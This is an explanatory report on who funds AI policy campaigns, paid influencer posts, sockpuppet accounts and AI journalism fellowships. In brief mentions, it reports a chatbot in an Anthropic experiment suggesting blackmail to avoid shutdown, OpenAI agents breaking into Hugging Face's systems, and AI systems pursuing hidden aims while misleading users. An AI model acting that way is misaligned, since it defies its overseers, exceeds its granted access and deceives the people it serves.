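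Leading the Future was more restrained in its statements to reporters. When the Washington Examiner covered Amodei's $1 million gift in July, the super PAC's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, praised the group's "clear, positive, and proactive agenda" and did not mention Amodei. Lonsdale had been blunter in November 2025, when he told CNBC that "crazy populists" could be about to "break all of this", but he was attacking their politics, not their funding.

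Leading the Future would have found it awkward to attack the pro-safety groups' donors, because its own money came mostly from one venture capital firm and one couple. Public First, by contrast, accused "anti-regulatory voices" of trying to buy the election. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, made the accusation to Transformer in the same exchange in which the group refused to discuss its own donors.

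## Who paid for online posts that praised AI or warned against it?

There is no public list of the TikTok videos, YouTube episodes and posts on X that groups on both sides have been paying for since 2025. Viewers usually have to rely on the creator to label a post as an ad and name the sponsor. They also can't tell whether the creator chose the words or took them from the sponsor's notes.

### $5,000 for a TikTok video

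In October 2025, Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, was preparing a multimillion-dollar ad campaign for federal AI rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By the following spring, it was also paying social media creators through marketing agencies. One of these agencies, SM4, invited Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, to take part. She described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release by The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, reprints long excerpts from her article.

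The agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to talk about "why beating China is so important". Build American AI supplied sample lines, one of which began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", wording that would have made an advertiser's message sound like the creator's own discovery. The speaker then worries that China could get personal data from her and her children and take American jobs.

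The campaign started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. A briefing document showed that Build American AI wanted to move on to left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. These audiences were probably more sceptical of the industry than Republican ones. People who follow a parenting account are also unlikely to expect an argument about AI policy there.

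Lorenz gave two examples from early April. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, made an Instagram video about using AI to stay organised and said "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and create jobs. Both women labelled their posts as ads, but neither named the advertiser or mentioned Build American AI. Neither replied to WIRED.

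A label like this may mislead viewers. Someone who saw "ad" on a video about getting organised with AI would probably assume that a software company was selling an app. Naming Build American AI would have helped only a little, because the group keeps most of its donors' names private.

The lines Lorenz quoted from the two posts do not repeat the sample text about China, so the creators may have chosen some of their own wording or received milder lines. The Tech Oversight Project called the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", but that is only partly right because both creators disclosed that someone was paying them.

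### The links behind the posts

In January 2026, conservative influencers began attacking a bill by Brian Mast, a Republican congressman from Florida, that would have let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. The posts started on January 15, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* reported that the influencers all seemed to be "reading from the same script". Model Republic is an investigative site published by The Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

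Similar wording is weak evidence of payment, since people on the same side of an argument often copy one another. In November, Model Republic published a larger investigation, Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which relied on the links in the posts. It found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles about AI over more than a year, and connected them to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company.

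The links worked like this:

1. An influencer posted a shortened bit.ly link to an article.
2. A reader who clicked on it passed, almost instantly, through an address at mycreator.studio. The address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, so the company running it could count the clicks each influencer had produced.
3. The reader arrived at the article. In many cases the final web address included a tag giving "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

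Dowdell searched X for posts whose links took this route and counted each article or page the links led to as a separate campaign. He found over 8,000 posts, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen AI campaigns. TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* reports that the investigation found about 6,000 more posts through other campaign links.

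His evidence that Urban Legend ran the system is strong. Besides the tags, he found that an older Urban Legend web address, which WIRED had identified in 2022, had sent readers through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. A creator who used those older links had told WIRED about a contract with the company. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* reports that the influencers' new links began using a different address the day after The Midas Project sent Urban Legend its findings. The timing strongly suggests that Urban Legend ran the old one.

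There is also good evidence that Urban Legend pays people who post such links. Dowdell found the company's terms for creators in an archived copy of its website code from 2023. They promised fees for "Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or other actions by readers. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links, including some about AI, advertised a way to become "a paid influencer" and linked to the company's sign-up page. But a tracked link does not prove that a particular post earned anything, because an influencer whose followers never clicked might get nothing under such terms.

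Most of the posts carried no sign that they were ads. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that X was slower than other platforms to offer a "Paid partnership" label and that paid campaigns often avoid labels to look "organic". The lack of a built-in label is a poor excuse, because an influencer can write "ad" in the post.

### Who hired Urban Legend?

The tracking codes identify the influencer and the campaign but not the client. The client could be the article's publisher, a company that benefits from the article, an advocacy group or another marketing agency. Urban Legend has worked for clients with conflicting aims, and three of the AI articles it promoted were cautious or pro-safety, so one client probably did not pay for all the promotion.

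Dowdell's best evidence about a client was a post labelled as an ad that mentioned Build American AI. If the label was accurate, Build American AI probably paid for that campaign, including any unlabelled posts that promoted the same page. The label is not evidence of who paid for the other posts.

The evidence about Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit promoting Trump's AI agenda, is weaker. Some campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel, who had accused Humans First of being an astroturf group. Innovation Council Action may have paid to promote them, but Schachtel or one of his readers could have paid instead. TechRadar reported that neither organisation replied to requests for comment, and Urban Legend declined to comment to Model Republic.

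Nvidia had an obvious interest in several of the campaigns, which promoted its letter on open-weight AI, an interview with Jensen Huang (then or until recently its chief executive), and the sale of H200 chips to China. Some Republicans in Congress opposed the chip sales, and posts from popular conservatives could have made it look as if Trump's supporters backed the sales. Cybernews reported that the influencers who supported the exports had a combined 14 million followers, though some people may be counted more than once.

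But the investigation found no conclusive link between Nvidia and the campaigns. Trump had approved the sales himself, so his political allies also had a reason to defend them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Proving that Nvidia paid for the campaigns would require an invoice, a contract or an account from someone who had worked on them.

Some news coverage claimed more than Dowdell had. He wrote that the influencers were "likely" paid, but Cybernews said in its opening that AI industry groups had paid all of them. His figure of more than 80 influencers covered all the AI campaigns, including attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke", but TechRadar said that more than 80 had promoted Nvidia's exports.

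The articles that the posts linked to may also have been advertising. Trending Politics, a conservative site, had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored. Upward News, which sells ads written as articles, published an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China, and someone created the first Urban Legend link to it within two and a half hours. Urban Legend's links also promoted every unsigned policy editorial that Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, published in its first two months. A reader could therefore have followed an unlabelled paid post to an article that the same client or someone else had also paid for.

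### A reporter named Michael Chen

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who was writing about a Tennessee AI bill for The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who could find no reporter by that name connected to the site. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) that Chen was probably software.

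Acutus had published 94 articles since late December 2025 without naming a writer, editor or owner. Johnston ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Such detectors can be wrong, but the website's code also suggested that AI was used. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background that the AI should use, and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer".

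The site also exposed its editing records. The median article went through review in 44 seconds, from the first correction to the last, and someone published it about 10 seconds later. The automated reviewer's final verdict on 42 of the articles was that they still needed revision. At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, had answered questions for the site, which he described on LinkedIn as the work of "a number of independent journalists".

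One Acutus article targeted the livelihood of John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of his video production company and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him.

Johnston connected the site to Leading the Future in several steps:

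- Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of the only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. The site had quoted him as an expert, and its articles often suited his firm's clients.
- Novus listed Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm whose staff had created American Resolve, as a client.
- Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, helps run Leading the Future.

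The connection between Acutus and Hynes is fairly convincing. The rest depends on business relationships between firms with many clients, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called it "not a smoking gun". Only about 15% of the site's articles were about AI. Others covered drug prices, housing and Senate races, which suggests that Acutus was a service for various clients rather than something Leading the Future built for itself.

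In a statement quoted by Obsolete, Leading the Future replied that "we were not aware of this platform until we saw the article" and said it did not use the platform. It said a third-party vendor appeared to have used it without Leading the Future's knowledge, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. Johnston had therefore been right to suspect a connection. Obsolete described the vendor as a contractor for Build American AI.

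The statement did not name the vendor or explain what work the vendor had done. Leading the Future may well not have known, since political groups often leave such details to contractors. But fees from its network could have paid for the articles, or for the email to Calvin. The Tech Oversight Project went too far when it wrote that Leading the Future was "behind" the site, because a contractor's use of Acutus does not show that Leading the Future created or controlled it.

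### "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer"

In June 2026, Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be enemies and regularly argued with each other. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "Jonathan Doomer", also known as John Doomer, claimed to have left his job to warn the world about it.

Part of the evidence was timing. Lorenz and Johnston report in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* that "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in Nevada. It posted ordinary jokes until October, when Build American AI began campaigning publicly. "Doomers are dumb" then switched to AI, and Jonathan Doomer began posting about AI the same day.

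One person or team probably ran both accounts, since two strangers would be unlikely to take up the same subject on the same day and immediately start quarrelling. The timing is weaker evidence of who ran them. People start new accounts every day, and an independent supporter of the industry might have turned to AI in October because Build American AI's campaign was in the news.

Who ran the Jonathan Doomer account matters because of what it posted. According to Lorenz and Johnston, quoted in Obsolete, the account responded to a warning about AI with a post showing an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Industry figures, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, blamed the attack on inflammatory language from "doomers". If Build American AI's contractors were running the account, people working for the industry had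 been posting the kind of language that its allies attributed to their opponents.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* stated as fact that Leading the Future had "funded" the accounts. Lorenz and Johnston's own summary said that the super PAC was "linked to" the accounts, which could mean a payment, a shared contractor or an employee posting in his spare time.

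Johnston was also part of the dispute he reported on. He wrote in April that an anonymous account belonging to "the same political machine" had been attacking him with AI-generated posts. His involvement gave him a motive to look for a connection, but also a good reason to investigate.

### Safety groups and YouTube

AI safety groups have also paid for online videos, and some have discussed it openly. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, told a newspaper that paid partnerships had greatly increased its audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

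Hank Green, SciShow's host, confirmed that he had done a paid post with ControlAI. He told the newspaper that he took a range of views on AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI had paid for an episode from a presenter who doubted its main warning, which suggests that it was buying access to his audience and not his endorsement. Viewers may not make that distinction when a presenter they trust explains a sponsor's concerns.

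The Future of Life Institute runs a larger programme, a "digital media accelerator" launched in 2025, which had funded 30 projects by April 2026. According to the application form on its website, the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month, enough for 20 videos at the price offered to creators in the Build American AI campaign. However, the institute funds whole projects, so the two programmes may not produce similar amounts of content for the money. Anyone who found the form could learn that the institute was paying for media about AI safety, but not which videos it had funded.

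The Frame Fellowship supports people who already have an audience. It brought together about a dozen creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and a woman who had been posting about romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of their content had to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted toward that share, as did videos about human extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and jobs.

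The fellowship's rule controlled the subject of the videos and left the conclusions to the creators, but the organisers could still influence those conclusions through their choice of speakers. At the closing event in Berkeley, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, described telling strangers "I think we might all die". Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, said that his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down had done badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video went on to reach 10 million views.

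A creator may get offers from both sides. In September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, described receiving such offers.

### What viewers could see

The table compares what reporters established about the posts themselves. The information about the safety groups comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported who was funding creators but not how the creators had labelled the videos.

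| Paid content | Labelled as paid? | Payer named in the post? | Who chose the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linke's and Madson's posts for Build American AI | Yes | No | The campaign supplied sample lines, but the quoted parts of the posts differ from the published sample |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns on X | Mostly not | One post mentioned Build American AI | Several influencers used similar language |
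| ControlAI's sponsored videos | Not reported | Not reported, though ControlAI and Green acknowledged the payment to the newspaper | Not reported |
| Frame Fellowship content | Not reported | Not reported | The fellowship set a quota for the subject |

The safety groups were more open with the press. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discussed their programmes under their own names, while Build American AI's campaign came to light through an influencer whom an agency had approached. But someone watching a video would not have seen what its sponsor told a newspaper. To find out whether ControlAI's viewers were better informed than Madson's followers, one would have to check the sponsored videos for a label and the sponsor's name.

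The sponsors also chose different kinds of creators. Safety groups mostly approached science educators and people who already posted about AI, whose audiences would expect to hear about it. Build American AI began with parenting and lifestyle accounts. The Frame Fellowship falls in between, because it recruited a creator known for romance novels and then required most of her posts to be about AI. Her followers would have had reason to want to know about that condition, even if no sponsor paid for a particular video.

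## Who funds the journalists and researchers behind the exposés?

The fiercest argument over who funds the exposés concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays reporters to cover AI at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. It also publishes Transformer, whose reporters uncovered much of what the public knows about both sides' election money. Most of the center's money comes from Coefficient Giving, which has also funded many AI safety groups.

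### The Tarbell Center's donors

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center in 2022. The charitable funding platform Manifund compiles a database from public sources, and the entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists almost $26 million in grants since 2022.

| Funder | Amount | Share of the recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
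| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,000 | Under 1% |

The database's total still includes $28,650 that the Tarbell Center raised through Manifund and returned in September 2026, in protest at Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, Sam Bankman-Fried's former colleague. The database also leaves out some donors, such as the Casey & Family Foundation, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists without an amount. But Coefficient's share would fall below half only if the missing donors had given more than $20 million in total.

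The Tarbell Center is open about its donors and fairly open about its aims. In a 2025 appeal to potential donors, it said it wanted to support 10,000 stories on AI by 2030 and to see reporters treat the subject with at least as much urgency as climate change. One obstacle it listed was journalists' scepticism that AI could endanger society or transform it within 20 years. It also wanted more investigations of industry lobbying, and gave SB 1047 and Leading the Future as examples.

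None of this requires reporters to reach a particular conclusion about a company or bill. But the Tarbell Center clearly has a view about which stories matter, one close to its main donor's. The only super PAC it mentioned was an industry one, although Public First Action did not exist at the time.

### Reporters on someone else's payroll

The fellowship lasts a year. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows take a remote course from June, attend a week-long summit and then work in a newsroom from September to May. The 2025 appeal offered stipends of up to $70,000. The program had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

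The Tarbell Center's rules bar it and its donors from any editorial control over what fellows write. The center says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That is a more neutral standard than Open Philanthropy set in its first advertisement for what became the Horizon fellowships, when it asked for alignment with its own interests.

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, found no sign that anyone had broken these rules. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told him that fellows answered to the newsrooms' own editors. These people would not speak on the record, and all had reason to defend a programme that supplied their newsrooms with free staff. Coefficient also told him it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

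Fellows have good reason to put their editors first, since many hope to get a permanent job. According to the 2025 appeal, 42% of people who completed the full-time fellowship went on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. Kai Williams, a reporter at the newsletter Understanding AI, moved from the Tarbell Center's support to the newsletter's own payroll, as its editor told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*.

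The money probably affects how much newsrooms write about AI more than what they say about it. NBC News took on its fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the next month. An outlet that is cutting staff is likely to keep an AI reporter who costs it nothing.

Tarbell Center fellows were also interviewing a person who had helped to fund their programme, which is awkward. In September 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, recommended a $10,000 grant to the center through Manifund. He said that several of its journalists had contacted him for articles and had asked better questions than many of their senior colleagues. He praised them for being critical, not for agreeing with him, and the center later returned the money with its other Manifund donations.

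### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025 the fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. One of the seven recipients was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund the Tarbell Center. OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about who had paid the author, according to Tani, and the network then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

OpenAI was right to object, because NBC News should have told readers from the start that a party in the dispute had given money to the organisation that funded the reporter's pay. But the institute's recorded gift was less than 1% of the Tarbell Center's funding, and the article's main facts were not in much doubt, since OpenAI had publicly defended the subpoenas.

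Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". That seems a little unfair, because a company can accept that an article is accurate and still want readers to know who paid for it. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

Tani also had a connection to disclose, because his outlet, Semafor, had taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing the fellow's work. He thought Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he suggested that, with trust in the media so low, editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He asked a leading expert on the ethics of nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

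### The Washington Examiner's count

In *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, published in the Washington Examiner in November 2025, Robert Schmad tried to measure the effect of donor funding on coverage. He reviewed articles by the 16 fellows in that year's class and found that AI safety and regulation were "among the topics that appeared most frequently".

He did not report how many articles he had read or what share dealt with safety, and he had no comparison group. Safety and regulation would probably rank high for almost any reporter who covered AI in 2025, since companies, Congress and state legislatures were all fighting over them. Comparing the fellows with other AI reporters in the same newsrooms over the same months could show whether the money made a difference.

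Schmad's examples included stories about chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, biased models, the energy that data centres use, and AI systems that pursue their own aims while misleading users. Only the last is a typical worry of effective altruists. Two years earlier, critics of the Horizon fellowships had complained that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing attention away from bias and misinformation. If stories about those subjects also count as evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence, nearly any critical article about AI would.

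Schmad included some evidence on the other side. The fellow at the South China Morning Post had written about a Chinese company whose researchers became more efficient with AI, and a few days later about a study of chatbots' flattery and its effects on mental health. He also pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any newsroom a reason to publish them, whoever pays the reporter.

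In his article, he made the same case about The Argument, a centre-left publication that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. He listed several of its headlines critical of AI, including one about suing AI companies. But the grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth, so the headlines are weak evidence that the publication was writing what its donor had paid for.

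### The objection to the Humans First story

The Dossier made a similar complaint in March 2026 about an NBC News story on Humans First. The Dossier called the framing sympathetic and attributed this partly to the reporter, whose salary came from the Tarbell Center.

The connection deserved a mention because Coefficient, the Tarbell Center's largest donor, had also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose staff set up Humans First. A reporter worried about upsetting Coefficient would have had a reason to treat Humans First kindly.

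But the story did little to help Humans First. NBC News got the group to confirm the Center for AI Safety's role, which supported much of The Dossier's account. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, later used NBC's reporting to attack the group, citing an organiser's years of work on climate campaigns with the left-wing Sunrise Movement. Even The Dossier treated the story as confirmation of its own work, although it brought up the NBC reporter's salary when his reporting did not support its case.

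### Grants for single stories

Besides fellowships, the Tarbell Center gives grants for individual pieces of reporting. In The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, Jordan Schachtel calculated from Tarbell's public records that the center paid an average of more than $7,600 per article, and up to $20,000. He presented the grants as pay for journalists who would portray AI as a catastrophe.

According to the 2025 appeal, the grants supported freelancers, staff reporters and small teams, so the money for one article may have paid several people or covered months of work. One grant supported an investigation of the weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, and another supported an MIT Technology Review article about energy.

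The number also changed as others repeated it. The subheading of Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* claimed that "Anti-Data Center Journalists" were making "$7,600-$20,000 an Article". It turned Schachtel's average into a minimum and described reporters on all kinds of AI stories as opponents of data centres.

Schachtel's better argument was that an organisation does not need to edit articles if it can choose which ones to fund. A panel of judges scores the applications, and the Tarbell Center's staff decide when the judges disagree. He is right, and the 2025 appeal supports him, because it describes the kinds of investigation the Tarbell Center hoped to see. Any foundation that pays for reporting on health or the climate has the same influence.

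His claim that readers have "no way of knowing" about the money went too far. These stories end with a notice that names the Tarbell Center, and his own article opened with that notice. A reader who had never heard of the center would need another search to connect it to Moskovitz.

Selection will matter more as the grants grow. In October 2026, Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported a major expansion of the Tarbell Center's funding through the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, gives the first grants as $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for another NPR project. The podcast alone will get almost as much as the $500,000 the Tarbell Center had planned for its whole 2026 pilot of grants to news organisations. A programme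 that depends on one large funder may find it harder to risk offending that funder than a freelancer would, who can take one grant and move on.

### Jordan Schachtel and Innovation Council Action

In November 2026, Model Republic identified Schachtel as senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump AI group that does not disclose its donors.

It is not clear when Schachtel took the position. Innovation Council Action announced its launch at the end of March 2026, according to Transformer, and The Dossier published its exposé of Humans First that same month. He may well have written it before he had any connection to the group. David Sacks promoted both the exposé and the new nonprofit, so the group's leaders could easily have noticed Schachtel because of the article. If so, the position resulted from the exposé and could not have influenced it.

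Neither The Dossier's response to NBC News nor its article about the Tarbell Center mentions Innovation Council Action. The omission was a failure to disclose if he was already advising the group at the time. Any article about AI policy that he has written since he started should mention that role, because readers would want to know that he advises a group campaigning on the subject.

In the response to NBC News, Schachtel asked readers to buy subscriptions and said these kept The Dossier free from pressure by "institutional donors". That could be true of the publication's finances even if its publisher also advised an advocacy group. But the NBC reporter was in much the same situation, because his employer was a news organisation and the money that worried Schachtel came from somewhere else.

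### Exposés that readers can check for themselves

Some of the other exposés require less trust in their authors. Demand Progress and Nirit Weiss-Blatt relied mostly on public records, and no funder could change what super PACs or grant-makers had already published. Model Republic published the data behind its investigation of influencers, so another researcher can follow the same links.

An author's allegiances are more likely to matter when the author decides what to count or what the numbers mean. The Washington Examiner disclosed the Bull Moose Project's politics, calling it an "America First advocacy group" when it reported the project's total. A group with those politics had a reason to count global health grants as money for left-wing causes. The Stanford Review's timestamps are easy to check, but its claim of a planned campaign was its own inference.

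The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the big technology companies, repeatedly made stronger claims than the journalists whose work it was promoting. Readers can correct for this by checking the original reporting, even if they know nothing about the group's donors.

Weiss-Blatt's opinions are just as easy to see. In an article about an AI documentary for the technology site Techdirt, she described several interviewees as "AI doomer figures". Her opinions are a reason to check how she chose the organisations on her map, but they are not evidence that anyone paid her to draw it.

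The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, has a more personal stake in the dispute because OpenAI subpoenaed it. Its income in 2024 was small, so it probably had no rich backer then, but this does not show who gave the money or who has funded it since.

### News organisations that do business with AI companies

Large news organisations can also have financial ties to the AI industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article about safety groups that pay influencers includes a notice that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, apparently because the Post produced the article. Such partnerships generally let an AI company use or display a publisher's work, often for a fee.

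The notice directly follows a passage about OpenAI, where readers are most likely to need it. The article was mostly about OpenAI's critics, so a suspicious reader could argue that the Post had an interest in making them look bad, but much of the article's evidence came from the safety groups themselves.

The partnership would be a better reason to check the article's claim that most AI experts see "no scientific support" for warnings of imminent danger to humanity. The claim suits OpenAI's side of the argument. It may be right, but the article names no survey or experts that would let a reader check it.

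AI companies also help pay for jobs in newsrooms. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, hired two AI engineering fellows through a programme that Microsoft and OpenAI support. The Lenfest Institute, which runs the programme, and another foundation paid for ProPublica's two posts. The fellows work on how AI can help with investigations and do not report on the industry, so the companies have less opportunity to influence coverage than a donor who pays for AI reporters. But a newsroom that relies on a company to support its technology work might still hesitate to investigate that company.

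### A test case: Transformer and Public First Action

When a writer has a financial tie to one side, readers have reason to suspect that the writer left out facts awkward for that side or accepted a favorable explanation too easily, and they can check for both. The tie does not show that the writer did either, and it does not make a correct figure wrong.

According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, Coefficient provides most of the publication's funding but has no say in which stories it covers or what they conclude. In the same policy, Transformer says it believes AI could transform society and might pose large risks. Public First Action campaigns for safeguards against those risks, and most of its super PACs' named donors came from the same circles as Coefficient's founders. Transformer still criticized the group in April 2026, which it probably would not have done if its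 funder had decided its coverage.

Instead, Transformer called it a "dark money" vehicle and said that Leading the Future was more open about who paid for its election work. Transformer also criticized the industry's side, pointing out that Perplexity, a government contractor, had given Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate company, Perplex AI.

Anyone could repeat Transformer's $5.5 million calculation from the super PACs' public reports and Anthropic's statement about its gift. The article's clearest overstatement was that the unnamed donors had all chosen to hide their identities. That error was also unfavourable to the safety group, so a reader looking only for bias in favour of AI safety would have missed it.

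The article did not mention Coefficient. Transformer promises to disclose their relationship when it reports on its funders or interviews their staff, and Public First Action was not one of those funders. Disclosure would still have helped, because the article discussed Public First Action's ties to effective altruism and many readers would not have known that Transformer had such ties too.

The case does not prove that Transformer is independent of its donor. Coefficient is not known to have given Public First Action any money, so the article did not criticise a known grantee. Transformer might also have wanted the group to oppose Leading the Future more effectively, since it argued that the secrecy weakened the group's attacks on its rival. Published articles also do not show which investigations an outlet decided not to pursue.

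Transformer's account of Humans First was a harder test of its independence, because Coefficient had also funded the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the group. Transformer still reported both the grants and the centre's role.

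## Did exposing the donors change anything?

Some groups changed their behaviour within days of an exposé, and in a few cases cited it as the reason. It is much harder to show that naming donors changed how people voted or changed the law.

### Contractors and coalition partners

Leading the Future said that after seeing The Midas Project's article about Acutus, the news site with no named staff, it had dropped the contractor that used the site. The article therefore almost certainly caused the dismissal, but outsiders could not check whether Leading the Future had really dropped the unnamed contractor.

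In early June 2026, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind the anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The admission confirmed a link that the two reporters had inferred partly from timing, but did not settle whether anyone at Build American AI had known about the accounts.

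Urban Legend, the influencer marketing company, apparently responded by trying to hide its later campaigns. It changed the address in its influencers' links, which made those campaigns harder to trace without giving readers any more information about who was paying.

Exposure had a clearer effect on groups that had joined a campaign without knowing who funded it. Two members of the child-safety coalition resigned when they learned that OpenAI was behind it, and they had no other obvious reason to leave. The effect on Humans First is less clear, because its leaders blamed its relaunch as a conservative group on differences between left and right as well as outside attacks.

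### The Brockmans' second $25 million

The super PAC Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the group told The New York Times the second half would arrive by the end of March. It never came, and in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt "terrible" about how much the super PAC was distracting people at the company. The public learned of the message only when the Times reported it on September 30.

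OpenAI employees had been complaining for weeks. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, said that no outside political group represented the company's views and called on groups campaigning on AI to be "honest about whom they represent" and to avoid astroturfing. Some employees welcomed the post. Transformer then reported that it had left out Lehane's part in setting up Leading the Future.

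Hashim and Irwin wrote that Transformer's reporting had helped fuel the backlash among OpenAI's staff. They work for Transformer, so they had an interest in saying so, but Lovely (2026) also gave the employees the main credit in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, a Semafor article that drew on internal Slack messages. Lovely writes Obsolete, the newsletter critical of the AI industry.

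The timing rules out some other explanations for Brockman's withdrawal. NDTV Profit linked it to employees' anger after the Bores race, but Stan dates Brockman's message to ten days after OpenAI's June 1 post, nearly two weeks before Bores lost. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, pointed to the company's safety problems after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed that incident in July, so it could not have caused the June decision, though it could have discouraged Brockman from reversing it.

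The money was already late at the end of March, before the reports on Acutus and the paid influencers came out in April and May, so the exposés can't have caused the delay. Brockman may simply have been slow to pay, or he may have had doubts of his own, since he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The exposés did increase pressure from staff, and that pressure is most likely why the late payment was then cancelled.

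This pressure depended on Brockman's support being public, and Leading the Future had already announced it in 2025. The new information was about what the network and its contractors were doing, and about Lehane's role. Employees who disliked those tactics knew that their own company's president was helping to pay for the network, and they could complain to him directly. Any other funders of Build American AI faced no such complaints because nobody knew who they were.

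Seven employees went further and gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to Brockman's reversal. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also claimed some credit, saying in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* that "the pressure is working" and that progressives had worked hard to make Leading the Future toxic. Brockman's message mentioned people at the company but not politicians, which fits pressure from employees better than pressure from Casar.

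### A quarter without donations

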